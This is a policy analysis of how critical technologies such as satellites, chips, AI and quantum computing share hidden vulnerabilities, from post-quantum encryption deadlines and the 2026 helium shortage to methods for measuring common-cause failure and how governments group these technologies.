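Low-orbit networks can switch to post-quantum encryption more easily because their satellites last only about five years. An operator that began launching satellites with post-quantum encryption in 2027 could replace most of its fleet by about 2032. It can update user terminals sooner if their processors have enough memory and their start-up checks allow a new signature method. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA's guidance tells operators to deal early with equipment that cannot be patched. For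 a satellite already in orbit, that may mean keeping it in service and adding a second layer of encryption between the equipment on the ground, which protects customers' messages but not the satellite's own software.

### Deadlines and progress

| Who | What must change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| US national security systems | New purchases | From 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 |
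| Google | Its own systems | 2029 |
| US federal agencies | Key exchange in the most important systems | 2030 |
| US federal agencies | Signatures in the most important systems | 2031 |
| US federal agencies | Everything else | 2035 |
| United Kingdom | Highest-priority systems | End of 2030 |

An executive order of June 2026 set the federal dates, but reports of them differ. Otto writes that the order moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) gives the staged dates in the table, and Otto's 2030 figure probably refers to the first of them. The dates may change again soon, since Soghoian notes that NIST has promised a faster timetable for retiring the old algorithms. Britain has kept its timetable, but Whitehouse said its dates "aren't optional".

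The easiest part of the switch is well advanced. According to Whitehouse, about 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection. A few browser makers and cloud companies handle most web traffic, so they could change most of it with automatic updates. But the share of traffic overstates progress, because a video service sends vastly more data than a water company's control system, even though each is one system to secure. The figure is also a poor guide to progress on signatures, which depend on new certificates, new hardware and many more organisations.

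In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Oracle joined Anthropic, Cloudflare, Google and OpenAI in supporting the faster switch. These companies can help their cloud customers, but they cannot update a satellite or an old factory controller. Soghoian worries that a rushed change could itself take down important systems, and cites the recent Federal Aviation Administration outage as an example of what network changes can do. Installing an untested update on a satellite may be more likely to disable it than leaving it exposed to attack for longer, but operators that delay until the last year will have to rush the update.

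### Quantum keys by satellite

In quantum key distribution (QKD), the sender encodes random bits in single photons. An eavesdropper who measures the photons disturbs them in a way that the sender and receiver can detect. They discard any suspect bits and use the rest as a secret key. Optical fibre absorbs too many photons over long distances, so researchers turned to satellites. China's Micius satellite, launched in 2016, distributed keys for a video call between Beijing and Vienna the following year. In 2025 a Chinese team reported using a much smaller satellite to share keys between China and South Africa, almost 13,000 kilometres apart. Europe is developing its own test satellite, Eagle-1.

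Quantum key distribution (QKD) is attractive because no later advance in mathematics would reveal a properly exchanged key. The AI discoveries of 2026 make that protection more valuable than it seemed a year ago. But the NSA does not recommend QKD for national security systems, and the NCSC does not endorse it for government or military use. In 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly concluded that QKD suits only niche uses and that post-quantum cryptography should come first.

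QKD does not verify who is at the other end, so the two sides need a secret they already share or a digital signature. Most signatures rely on mathematical problems that an attacker might solve, which is the risk QKD is meant to avoid. Many satellite systems work as relays that hold both customers' keys, so the customers have to trust the operator. The equipment is expensive and can leak information through physical flaws that software cannot fix. An attacker who cannot read the key can still stop the exchange by blocking the light.

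Capacity is another limit. The small Chinese satellite delivered about a million secret bits in its best single pass. Encryption that relies on no mathematical assumption needs one bit of key for every bit of message, so that pass would protect about 130 kilobytes, roughly one small photograph. If users treat the bits as AES keys instead, they can protect far more data but must trust AES. They could get much the same result by sending a courier with a disk of random keys, as armed forces have long done for important links.

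### The same weakness in every product

Encryption is an unusual shared vulnerability because buying from another company may not reduce it. For example, if Starlink and OneWeb both sign their software using elliptic-curve cryptography, one mathematical discovery could threaten both networks at once. This would be a common-cause failure even if the two companies shared no suppliers, factories or staff.

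Stockpiling chips can make the problem worse. A reserve protects a manufacturer against a blockade of Taiwan, but chips stored in 2026 may contain signature checks that nobody can change. The manufacturer would then have to choose between using vulnerable chips and throwing away its reserve.

Protection requires different mathematics and the ability to change algorithms quickly. NCSC's *Cryptographic agility* urges organisations to keep up with cryptography, which is now developing faster than they are used to. CIRG recommends systems whose algorithms engineers can replace quickly, and hybrids, which combine two methods so that an attacker has to break both. Many websites already combine an elliptic curve with ML-KEM. But a large quantum computer would break the elliptic curve, which Valsorda suspects is already weak, so the combination may offer little more protection than ML-KEM alone.

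A hybrid of two post-quantum methods would be safer if they relied on unrelated mathematical problems. NIST already has a signature standard based on fingerprint functions, called SLH-DSA, and in 2025 it chose HQC, a key-exchange method based on error-correcting codes, as a backup to ML-KEM. CIRG calls for more such alternatives, even if they are less efficient. Satellite operators would have the most trouble with that inefficiency, because the shortest standard SLH-DSA signature is 7,856 bytes long and would occupy one Galileo satellite's authentication channel for 52 minutes.

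## How can the risk of a shared failure be measured?

When technologies rely on the same encryption method or the same gas, separate assessments hide the chance of losing them together, and the gap widens as more technologies share the input. Suppose that three technologies each have a 5% chance of failing in a given year for a reason of their own. All three also stop if one shared input fails, which has a 5% chance too. An analyst who studies any one of them has to allow for both causes:

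1 − (0.95 × 0.95) = 9.75%

All three reports correctly give this figure. A minister who treats the three risks as independent would then estimate the chance of losing everything in the same year as:

0.0975³ ≈ 0.09%, or about once in 1,100 years

But losing the shared input is enough to stop all three. The chance that they fail separately in a year when the input holds up adds very little:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.05³) ≈ 5.01%, or about once in 20 years

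The true figure is about 54 times higher. Sharing a supplier concentrates failures in the same year without making them more common overall. If each technology had its own supplier with the same 5% risk, the chance of losing at least one technology would be 26.5%, compared with 18.5% when they share one.

Reliability engineers describe this with the beta factor, the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. In nuclear plants, they estimate it from decades of records on pumps and valves, and it is often below 10%, compared with about half in the example. Nobody has comparable records for helium or gallium supplies, and composite indices that rank countries by technological strength do not estimate joint failures. Analysts therefore look for shared inputs in other data, and the helium shortage of 2026 is a good test of whether they would have found such an input.

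### Screening trade statistics

After the Covid-19 pandemic, European governments wanted to know which foreign goods they could not easily do without. The European Commission's *Strategic dependencies and capacities* (2021) started with imports of more than 5,000 products and selected those that came from a few countries, that Europe bought mostly from outside the EU, and that Europe imported more than it exported. The Commission used exports as a rough sign of whether European factories could replace the imports.

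This left 390 products, according to the National Board of Trade Sweden's *De-risky business* (2026), a review of the EU's methods. Officials judged 137 of them to be in sensitive areas such as health, defence and energy. China supplied about half of these by value. For 34 products, Europe had little prospect of finding other suppliers or making the goods itself.

Researchers have revised the method twice since then. In *An enhanced methodology to monitor the EU's strategic dependencies and vulnerabilities*, Arjona, Connell García and Herghelegiu (2023) used data that trace goods to the country that made them, and found 204 dependent products in sensitive areas. In March 2026 Bonnet and colleagues, writing for the Commission's trade department, replaced export data with data on what European factories produce and used a statistical method to set the cut-offs.

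| Version | Import-dependent products | In strategic sectors | Hardest to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2021 | 390 | 137 | 34 |
| EU, March 2026 | 835 | 378 | |
| Sweden, June 2026 | 818 | 323 | 97 |

Most of the increase from 390 to 835 probably comes from the new method, so it does not show that Europe became twice as dependent on imports in five years. The criteria for substitution make an even bigger difference. The EIB, the EU's investment bank, reports that 272 products from an earlier period met tests like the Commission's, but only 29 were left when analysts counted just those for which Europe relied mainly on outside imports and buyers had very little scope to switch suppliers.

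The Swedish version shows how much depends on the cut-offs. Lundqvist and Johannesson (2026), in *Strategic Dependencies in Swedish Imports*, started with about 9,200 product codes and applied four tests:

1. Imports from outside the EU have an HHI above about 6,000 and make up more than half of Sweden's supply. This left 818 codes.
2. The product is on an existing list of strategic goods, which left 323.
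3. World exports of the product have an HHI above about 2,500, so Sweden would struggle to find another source. This left 97.
4. More than half of the imports come from countries that have restricted exports or are under EU sanctions, which left 47.

Norway accounts for 56% of the value of the first list but only 6% of the third, while China's share rises from 15% to 46%. The method is therefore good at separating large suppliers from those that Sweden would find hard to replace. But the cut-offs in the first and third tests are set so that a quarter of products will always exceed each one, however safe trade becomes.

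A product also has to pass the tests in the latest year and in at least two of the previous four, which removes brief fluctuations. But this rule can also drop a product from the list because its supplier has restricted exports of it. For example, China began requiring licences for lithium hydroxide exports in 2025, and Sweden's imports from China fell sharply. Lundqvist and Johannesson ran a separate check to catch such cases.

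In December 2025, the European Commission's *Strengthening EU economic security* set out a simpler indicator. It treats a dependency as potentially high-risk if one foreign country or operator controls at least 60% of the EU's supply. Four other signs can also be enough: the input matters to many sectors, it is critical to defence or key technologies, the supplier country has used or threatened to use trade as a weapon, or government support has created excess capacity. The EU's law on raw materials has a different limit, 65% from any one country by 2030. Both numbers are policy choices, not points at which supply suddenly becomes dangerous.

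These methods would probably have missed the risk that a helium shortage posed to chipmaking. The six-digit product codes in the EU's screening group helium with neon, krypton and xenon. Sweden's eight-digit codes separate it, but the third Swedish test uses world export data, which has only six-digit codes. More fundamentally, the screening and the 60% indicator cover only Europe's own supplies, so, like American studies of domestic supply, they could not show that Taiwan's chipmakers relied on Qatar for helium. An official could have flagged helium as an input to many sectors, but only after learning what those sectors use it for.

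An older EU method did flag helium as a risk. Statistics Netherlands' *Critical raw materials* reproduces the EU list of March 2023, which includes helium, although the American lists at the time did not. The European Commission (2023) had screened 70 candidate materials, few enough for specialists to consider each one. The list did not include an estimate of which industries would fail together without helium.

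Trade data can also give a warning once a disruption begins. The Commission's SCAN system looks for imports whose prices rise while their volumes fall, according to the National Board of Trade Sweden. It would have detected the helium shortage only after the news had reported that the plants had stopped, because containers that had left Qatar before the war kept arriving in March.

### Following a shock from industry to industry

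Input-output models can trace the indirect links that trade screening misses. A table records what each industry buys from every other industry, and the simplest models treat those purchases as a fixed recipe:

output = the smallest value of (input available ÷ input needed per unit of output)

If making $100 of electronics takes $2 of gas and $30 of parts, a factory with half the gas it needs can make only half as much, even with all the parts. Its customers then receive fewer electronics and may have to cut their own output.

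Mishra and colleagues built a model of this kind in April 2026 to study the loss of Qatari gas. It divides the economies of 163 countries into 65 sectors each, or 10,595 national industries in all. They first cut all sales from Qatar's gas sector by 30%, 50% or 70% and allowed no other adjustment. They then repeated the 30% cut but let the six largest producers outside the Gulf redirect their gas. In a final version, those producers could also increase output, and trade between all industries could grow to carry the extra output.

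India, China and South Korea lost the most in the first scenario. The United States buys almost no gas from Qatar, but American consumers also lost heavily because they buy goods from Asian factories that use Qatari gas. Redirecting gas helped China, South Korea and the United States a great deal, India much less and Pakistan not at all.

The size of the losses depends heavily on the assumptions. In the final scenario, China lost about $630 billion of output when the model allowed producers to expand by 5%, and almost nothing when it allowed 10%. Nobody knows in advance which figure is closer to what producers could manage, so the model is more useful for showing who is exposed than for predicting how much they would lose.

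The model does not fully determine how losses are distributed among countries. It finds the flows that give the largest world total, as if one planner directed every shipment, but several sets of flows can give the same total. If two countries each need 10 units of gas and only 10 are left, every way of dividing them may produce the same total output, yet one country could get all the gas it needs or none. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that results for individual countries might differ in another equally good solution. The model also leaves out hoarding by governments, which leads it to underestimate losses, and companies' use of reserves and responses to prices, which leads it to overestimate them.

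Helium has no sector of its own in this model, so the paper's long discussion of it relies on other sources. The model treats gas from different countries as interchangeable, so it can replace Qatar's exports with Australian gas. But the paper notes that Australia has no equipment to capture helium from its gas. In the model, a chip factory could therefore recover from a helium shortage that would continue in reality.

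More detailed sectors would help, but the model would still drop some very cheap inputs. To keep the calculation manageable, it excludes any input that costs less than one hundred-thousandth of the buyer's output, on the assumption that such inputs are probably easy to replace or not critical. For an industry with $1 trillion of output, that excludes every input worth less than $10 million a year. Helium for chipmaking, at roughly $500 million, would stay in the model if it had its own sector. Gallium might not, because all the gallium the United States used in a year cost less than $6 million before China's controls.

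One method is to combine detailed product data with an input-output table. Solvay Brussels School's *Strategic global supply chains* does this for raw materials from China. It measures how directly European industries rely on these materials, then traces the effects of a disruption through those industries' customers. This can reveal indirect exposure, but only to the materials that analysts have already chosen to include.

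### Why a cheap input can do so much damage

Losing a cheap part can stop the production of something expensive, as car makers found in 2021. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, compare the immediate damage with the damage after everyone has had time to adjust:

short-run loss, at most = share of the input lost × value of all final goods that need it
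long-run loss ≈ share of the input lost × normal spending on the input

They give computer chips as an example. A 5% loss in a $500 billion market costs about $25 billion in the long run, because buyers eventually pay a little more or find alternatives. In the short run, it could stop production of 5% of the $5 trillion of final goods that contain chips, a loss of $250 billion.

Network researchers call a measure of a node's importance its centrality, so the short-run figure can serve as a disruption centrality. A chain with three nodes and invented numbers shows how it works. A helium plant sells to a chip factory, which sells to a server maker, and each buyer needs the input:

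| Node | Annual sales | Long-run loss from a 10% cut | Short-run loss from a 10% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helium | $1 million | $0.1 million | $100 million |
| Chips | $200 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Servers | $1 billion | $100 million | $100 million |

In the short run, all three nodes are equally important, although the servers cost a thousand times as much as the helium. If rocket launches worth $500 million a year also need helium, a 10% cut in helium could cost $150 million, while the loss from a 10% cut in chips stays at $100 million. An input that several technologies share therefore scores higher on this measure, even when it is the cheapest item in the chain.

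A study of Japan's 2011 earthquake by Carvalho and colleagues, cited by Elliott and Jackson, supports the idea that losses grow as they spread. Disruption within the damaged area reduced national growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, but the estimated total was 0.47 points once the researchers included customers and suppliers elsewhere.

Still, the short-run figure is usually an upper limit. Some buyers have a second supplier or another way to make the product, and sellers can direct the remaining supply to the most valuable uses. Suppose party balloons worth $10 million use as much helium as the chip factory. If both lose 10% of their helium, the economy loses $101 million of servers and balloons. If the chip factory gets all it needs, the balloon sellers lose 20% of their helium and the economy loses only $2 million. Gas companies similarly gave priority to chipmaking and medicine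 in 2026.

The real helium shortage shows how far apart the two estimates can be. Qatar made a third of the world's helium. A third of the $5 trillion of goods that contain chips is about $1.7 trillion, which is more than 2,000 times a third of the world's annual spending on helium, about $0.7 billion at 2025 base prices. Chip production apparently did not fall, so the actual damage was much closer to the lower estimate. Disruption centrality would have identified helium as a risk if the network had included it, but it would also have greatly overstated the harm.

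Baqaee and Farhi (2019) explain the cases between these extremes in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*. The damage from a shock depends on how much the economy spends on the input and, if the shock is large, also on how easily buyers can use something else. If they have no good substitute, the input's price rises faster than its use falls, so it takes up a growing share of total costs, and each further unit lost does more damage than the one before.

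Helium makes up about 0.1% of the value of chips, if the industry spends $500 million on it and sells $500 billion of chips. A standard formula for an input that is hard to replace is:

chip output = [0.001 × h⁻⁴ + 0.999]^(−1/4)

Here h is the fraction of the normal helium supply that remains. The exponent of −4 is an assumption that represents very limited substitution. The table compares the formula with a simple estimate from cost and with a fixed recipe:

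| Helium lost | Output lost, judged by cost alone | Output lost if helium is hard to replace | Output lost with a fixed recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.01% | 10% |
| One third | 0.03% | 0.1% | 33% |
| Half | 0.05% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.09% | 45% | 90% |

Under the formula, losing a third of the helium would reduce chip output too little for most observers to notice, which resembles what happened in 2026. But losing 90% would cut output almost in half. An analyst who concluded from 2026 that helium hardly matters would badly underestimate the effect of a larger shortage.

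Broad sectors make this mistake more likely. The chemical industry sells paint, fertiliser and industrial gases, and customers can replace many of these products. An average for the whole sector will make substitution look fairly easy, even if one gas is nearly impossible to replace.

### Mapping companies from public documents

Companies, unlike sectors, can be tied to particular factories and contracts. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) traces the links between companies and other organisations involved in AI. The researchers started with 36 developers of large AI models and ran Google searches about each one for every month since November 2022. They then used a language model to extract from the results who supplies, funds, owns or competes with whom. By October 2026 they had more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 after removing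 those that rarely appeared.

Each supply link has a direction, so a user can trace the links upstream from an AI company to a cloud provider, a chip designer and a foundry. Anyone can check the document that supports a link. The map omits private contracts, however, and is most detailed around the large developers where the search began.

Before the war, a map like this would probably have included TSMC but not the companies that sell it helium, because articles about AI developers seldom mention a Taiwanese factory's gas supplier. By late 2026 many articles had connected helium with AI, so the same search might find the link now, after the shortage has already happened. The number of links can also mislead because it partly reflects publicity. Nvidia is in the news every day, unlike Konoshima Chemical, a key supplier of material for pulse-tube coolers.

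Company maps may be more useful when combined. An analyst could list every supplier upstream of AI, do the same for quantum computing, and look for names on both lists. MIT CTL's map of 160 quantum companies and materials would be a good starting point for the quantum list. Any match would need further investigation, because a company such as AMD could sell different chips to each industry from different production lines.

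### What the data leave out

Most of the missing information belongs to companies. A chipmaker knows its own suppliers but often not its suppliers' suppliers, and it has good reason to keep what it knows secret. The National Board of Trade Sweden found that companies struggled to answer the EU's first round of technology risk assessments without revealing trade secrets. The Commission has since turned to selected companies and experts. This may bring better answers, but less competitive firms have more reason to take part, because a finding of high risk could win them protection from foreign rivals. Confidentiality also leaves gaps in official statistics, hiding 18% of the Swedish production figures that Lundqvist and Johannesson needed.

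Private companies sell some of this information. Jackson advises one of them, Altana AI, and holds stock options in it.

Analysts also know little about stocks. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, found that media estimates of chipmakers' neon stocks ranged from one month's supply to twelve. The difference can determine whether a shortage causes a shared failure. In the opening example, suppose that stocks allow each technology to survive half of all shortages of the shared input. Each separate report would then show a risk of 7.4%, whether the three stocks run out independently or together. But the chance of losing all three technologies is about 0.7% if each stock lasts or runs out independently, and about 2.5% if the outcome depends only on the length of the shortage, so that all the stocks run out together.

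The time needed to find a substitute is just as important and even harder to look up. Elliott and Jackson cite research in which companies could hardly replace one input with another within three months but had some success within a year. For a specific part, this time may depend on a customer's testing rules or on one engineer's experience.

A stress test avoids the need to estimate how likely a disruption is. It assumes that a supply has stopped and calculates how long production could continue:

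days until the stock runs out = days of stock ÷ share of supply lost

A chipmaker with 90 days of helium that loses 65% of its deliveries could run normally for about 138 days. If a new supplier needs 180 days to start, the chipmaker will be short of helium for about six weeks. MIT researchers working with Ford made a similar comparison and found that some of the largest potential losses came from suppliers of inexpensive parts. The EU's raw materials law provides for stress tests of strategic materials and requires some large manufacturers to examine their own supply chains.

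Analysts have to add up companies' emergency plans, because companies that each pass a test alone may still run short together. Suppose three buyers each plan to take 40 million cubic metres of helium from the cavern in Beaumont, Texas, in an emergency. Each would pass its own test, but together they would need 120 million cubic metres, and the cavern holds about 85 million.

Expert judgement helps most in deciding which supplies to test. Vidal Bustamante and Burke learned about many of the quantum industry's weak points by interviewing people who build the machines. These people know whether a material has a substitute and who makes it. They are less reliable at predicting how a shortage will affect a whole industry, as the forecasts of March 2026 showed. They are also unlikely to know what a foreign government intends. The National Board of Trade Sweden notes that the Nexperia dispute caught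 European officials unprepared, and recommends closer work with intelligence agencies.

Experts' probabilities can be useful even when they are vague. Suppose specialists agree that the three technologies share an input but put its yearly risk of failure anywhere between 2% and 10%. The chance of losing all three is then between about 2% and 10%. Multiplying the separately reported risks, as if the failures were independent, would give between 0.03% and 0.3%. The lowest estimate that accounts for the shared input is more than six times the highest that ignores it, so finding out that the input is shared matters more here than knowing its exact risk.

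## How do governments and research institutes group these technologies today?

Governments and research institutes put AI, chips, quantum computing and satellites on the same lists, usually for purposes such as deciding which exports need a licence or which research to fund. A list can serve such a purpose well without showing how the technologies depend on one another. Analysts are unlikely to find an input that several technologies share unless somebody asks them to look across those technologies at once.

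### Europe's ten areas

In October 2023 the EU listed ten technology areas as critical to its economic security. It chose four to study immediately with member states: advanced semiconductors, AI, quantum technologies and biotechnology. The *Commission Recommendation on critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023) gives three criteria for the choice: how far a technology could transform other sectors, whether it had both civilian and military uses, and whether it could be used to violate human rights.

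All three criteria concern what people could do with a technology, not what its makers need to buy. The Commission worried mainly about technology leakage, where foreign states might obtain European know-how and use it to strengthen their armed forces. On that basis, biotechnology belongs with chips and AI, even if it shares few suppliers with them. The Commission could leave satellites for later, although they share memory chips, FPGAs and gallium with other technologies on the list.

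Satellite communications have no heading of their own. In the European Commission's *List of 10 critical technology areas for the EU's economic security* (2023), the things a satellite network needs fall into at least five of the ten areas:

| What a satellite network needs | EU technology area |
|---|---|
| Processors and high-frequency chips | 1. Advanced semiconductors |
| Secure connections and cybersecurity on the ground | 5. Connectivity, navigation and digital |
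| Spacecraft, low-orbit links and satellite time | 7. Space and propulsion |
| Solar cells | 8. Energy |
| Refined gallium and germanium | 10. Materials, manufacturing and recycling |

A team that studied only the space area could easily treat the chips and metals as outside its scope. But the Commission told assessors to examine each technology's supply chain, including present and expected chokepoints. A thorough study of quantum computers would therefore cover their FPGAs, and a thorough study of satellites might cover the same parts, but someone would still have to compare the two reports to find the overlap.

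### What the first assessments ran into

The Commission wanted the four assessments by the end of 2023. According to the National Board of Trade Sweden, it had completed them by September 2026 but not the other six, which include connectivity and space. Satellite communications therefore still had no assessment of this kind, although the EU's Observatory of Critical Technologies monitors supply chains for space and defence.

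People involved in the first round told the board that they had needed clearer methods, better coordination and more information. Coordination is difficult partly because the EU handles most trade policy, while its 27 member states remain responsible for national security. The Commission can organise an assessment, but national governments hold much of the evidence and expertise. Companies also worried about their trade secrets.

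Methods differ even between EU laws. The raw materials law limits dependence on one country to 65%. The Chips Act, the EU's semiconductor law, sets no such limit, and officials must consider how severe a disruption is, how long it may last and which industries it would affect. A third law, on emergencies in the single market, sets out when the Commission may begin closer monitoring. An official comparing a gallium risk with a chip risk would have to weigh a percentage against a qualitative assessment. The board recommends more consistent definitions and criteria.

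The next round will probably begin with selected segments of the remaining areas. The board does not give a single reason for this, but the problems of the first round suggest that whole areas were too broad to assess at once. "Quantum technologies" alone covers computers, sensors, communications and cryptography, which have different suppliers and customers. In a narrower study, the Commission needs fewer experts and can ask companies more precise questions. It also seems to want possible remedies earlier, while the assessment is still under way.

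How the Commission draws the boundaries will strongly affect what each study covers. A study of satellite terminals might include only a paragraph on FPGAs, whereas a study of FPGAs would have to cover satellites, quantum controllers and radar.

Outsiders cannot check whether the first four studies compared their findings, because the Commission planned to classify the final results. One public policy followed in January 2025, when the Commission asked member states to review outbound investment (money that European companies and funds put into foreign businesses) in semiconductors, AI and quantum technologies, but not biotechnology. Baker McKenzie's *EU issues recommendation on outbound investment screening mechanisms* (2025) says the review covers deals made since the start of 2021, with risk assessments due by 30 June 2026. Unlike the American rules, the review does not single out any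 country, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *The EU Commission urges Member States to review outbound investments* (2025).

In December 2025 the European Commission added a different grouping, based on the type of danger. Its six high-risk areas are supply chains, inbound investment, the defence and space industries, leadership in critical technologies, sensitive data, and critical infrastructure. Chips appear mainly under supply chains, quantum technology under technology leadership, and satellites under both the defence and space industries and critical infrastructure.

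This arrangement is better suited to finding vulnerabilities that several technologies share. Under supply chains, for example, the Commission warns that several sectors could be disrupted if they all rely on one cloud provider or on digital services that a foreign supplier can switch off. The Commission also promised to assess specific supply chains faster, and it treats an input's role in several sectors as a sign of high risk.

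### American lists

In the United States, different agencies keep different lists. The best known comes from the White House, which in February 2024 named 18 areas of critical and emerging technology. It listed AI, advanced computing, semiconductors, quantum information, communications networks, satellite navigation and timing, and space systems separately. According to the *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2024), a subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council coordinated the choice of areas with the National Security Council and had to update the list at least every two years.

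The list had modest uses. The White House (2024) called it a resource for work with allies, and the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reports that it guided efforts to attract foreign scientists and engineers. The White House normally sets research budget priorities in a separate annual memorandum. Officials can make visas easier for quantum engineers to get without knowing about the field's dependencies, such as who supplies its refrigerators.

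The White House revised its list of critical technologies in August 2026. CADE's *White House revises US critical technology priorities for national security* puts the new number of areas at 14, while The Next Web's *White House tech strategy leaves open-weight AI off its critical list* puts it at 15. The additions include post-quantum cryptography and integrated photonics (chips that guide light). Both could serve several technologies, since satellites and data centres need new encryption, and light-guiding chips are useful in data centres, photonic quantum computers and laser links between satellites.

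Tom's Hardware's *White House cuts data centers, batteries, and AR from the US critical* reports that the White House also removed data centres. Their removal seems odd given how much AI companies are spending on them, but a technology missing from the list may still be essential to the country. The White House's *Critical and Emerging Technologies List Update* (2026) states that it does not cover every technology important to national security and that its examples are incomplete.

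The strategy that accompanies the list, the White House's *National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026), is more relevant to shared failures. It calls for continuing assessments that include "technology-based single points of failure". It also describes three kinds of backup: a copy kept somewhere else, a reserve for use after an incident, and technology that performs the same function but has different weaknesses. Its example is America's nuclear forces, which use submarines, land-based missiles and bombers so that no single breakthrough can defeat all three.

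Two satellite networks would fail that last test if both relied on the same kind of digital signature. American agencies could find many such cases if they applied the test across technologies. In August 2026 the assessments were still a plan.

### Investment rules and export controls

American outbound investment rules, which took effect in January 2025, cover semiconductors, quantum technologies and AI in China, including Hong Kong and Macau. The government introduced them to keep American money and business expertise from helping to build China's military technology. Investors must avoid some deals and report others to the Treasury.

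The Treasury's original rules define each technology separately, but there are some links between the definitions. An AI model falls under the ban if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it, whatever its purpose. Ten thousand Nvidia B200 accelerators could do that many in about a week at less than half their rated speed, so the threshold is in effect a measure of chip use. In quantum computing, the ban covers companies that make whole computers or critical components such as dilution refrigerators and pulse-tube coolers.

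Congress put the investment programme into law in 2025. The White House now lists supercomputers and hypersonic weapons alongside the original three technologies and plans to extend the restrictions. Hypersonic weapons joined the list because of what China's armed forces could do with them, which is again unrelated to shared suppliers.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced export controls on both quantum and chipmaking items, including quantum computers above certain limits, advanced chipmaking equipment, and the know-how for making the newest type of transistor. A quantum computer with 34 to 99 qubits needs an export licence if its basic two-qubit operation fails no more than once in 10,000 attempts. For one with 100 to 199 qubits, the limit is once in 1,000. The controls also cover powerful dilution refrigerators, pulse-tube coolers and the purified silicon used for spin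 qubits.

Diplomacy explains much of this grouping. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls, decides by consensus, so any member, including Russia, can block new controls. The United States and several allies therefore adopted similar national rules for items they already agreed on. These rules exempt many exports to countries with equivalent controls.

Export officials have to identify exact components, so they often know more about technical dependencies than people who compile broad technology lists. But they choose components because a rival would struggle without them, so an input that the United States itself needs and cannot make, such as a Japanese compound inside the cooler, may never appear on their lists.

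### The Pentagon's six priorities

In November 2025 the Pentagon cut its list of critical technology areas from 14 to six. Emil Michael, its head of research, said "fourteen priorities in truth means no priorities at all". The six are applied AI, biomanufacturing, supplying troops under attack, quantum and battlefield information, directed-energy weapons, and hypersonic missiles, according to Breaking Defense's *From lasers to logistics* (2025).

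To make Michael's list, a technology had to match the defence secretary's priorities, suit projects lasting 12 to 36 months, and need coordination between parts of the department. *War Department narrows technology development focus to half dozen areas* (Lopez, 2025) also describes the emphasis on speed. The list was still in use in October 2026, when the Pentagon announced a partnership with the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel to test commercial prototypes from the six areas, as Newsroom America reports.

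Quantum technology is now grouped with wireless networks and sensors because all of them could help troops communicate and navigate when an enemy jams radio or GPS. Officials who manage them together can ask whether a quantum sensor could guide an aircraft as a backup if GPS failed. Separate managers for quantum technology and navigation could easily miss that question.

Microelectronics and space no longer have their own headings in the Pentagon's list of six technology areas. Breaking Defense suggests that space projects might move to the quantum and information group, and that chip projects could fit into several groups. This regrouping may make shared weaknesses harder to see. If four programmes depend on the same chip factory, each manager may assume that another is dealing with the risk. However, the Pentagon kept the specialists who had led the old areas and says it will continue to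 invest in technologies outside the six.

### China's five-year plan

China groups technologies by what it wants its industries to achieve. In October 2025 the Communist Party published its proposals for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. They call for exceptional measures to make breakthroughs in integrated circuits, machine tools, advanced instruments, basic software, advanced materials and biomanufacturing. They list quantum technology separately, with nuclear fusion and 6G networks, as a "future industry". The Party wants companies to use AI throughout the economy, and it treats space as both an industry and a national ambition.

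The proposals call for progress along the whole supply chain, from materials and tools to finished products. A government that wants to make its own AI chips also needs design software, lithography machines and pure chemicals. Chinese planners therefore have a strong reason to trace these dependencies, which an American visa official can ignore.

China's policies mainly aim to stop foreign governments from cutting off its supplies, which is a narrower goal than preventing shared failures. If one Chinese factory replaced three foreign suppliers, China would be safer from sanctions but more exposed to a fire at that factory. Some inputs, such as helium, are also hard to replace at any price.

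### An index that adds the technologies together

Research institutes mostly compare how strong countries are. The Harvard index by Rosenbach and colleagues scores 25 countries in five sectors and combines the results into one number. To decide how much each sector should count, the researchers rated it from 1 to 5 on six criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Chips | AI | Biotechnology | Space | Quantum |
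|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geopolitical significance | 30% | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Systemic leverage | 25% | 5 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Contribution to GDP | 15% | 5 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Military as well as civilian use | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Supply-chain risk | 10% | 5 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Time to maturity | 10% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Weighted rating | | 5.00 | 3.65 | 3.20 | 2.30 | 1.00 |
| Share of the total (15.15) | | 33.0% | 24.1% | 21.1% | 15.2% | 6.6% |
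| Final weight | | 35% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

The final weights are the shares rounded to the nearest 5%. (The index's notes give quantum's share as 6.8%, apparently an arithmetic error.) These weights depend heavily on a few judgements. If the researchers had rated quantum's geopolitical significance 3 instead of 1, its weighted rating would have been 1.60, its final weight would have been 10%, and the weight for chips would have fallen to 30%. Governments that restrict exports of quantum computers might well consider 3 more realistic.

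The researchers accounted for links between sectors by including systemic leverage, which is how much a sector helps other sectors advance. This gives chips more weight in every country's score, but it does not show whether a particular country's AI companies depend on foreign chips. Supply-chain risk also raises the weight of a risky sector without lowering the score of a country exposed to that risk.

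A simplified version with only AI and chips shows the problem:

combined score = (25 × AI score + 35 × chip score) ÷ 60

Suppose that Country A scores 60 in both sectors, while Country B scores 100 in AI and 31.4 in chips:

Country A: (25 × 60 + 35 × 60) ÷ 60 = 60
Country B: (25 × 100 + 35 × 31.4) ÷ 60 ≈ 60

The two countries tie. Yet if Country B cannot make the advanced chips its AI needs, a blockade could greatly weaken it, while Country A could carry on. Adding the scores lets a strength in one sector offset a weakness in another, even when the stronger sector cannot work without the weaker one.

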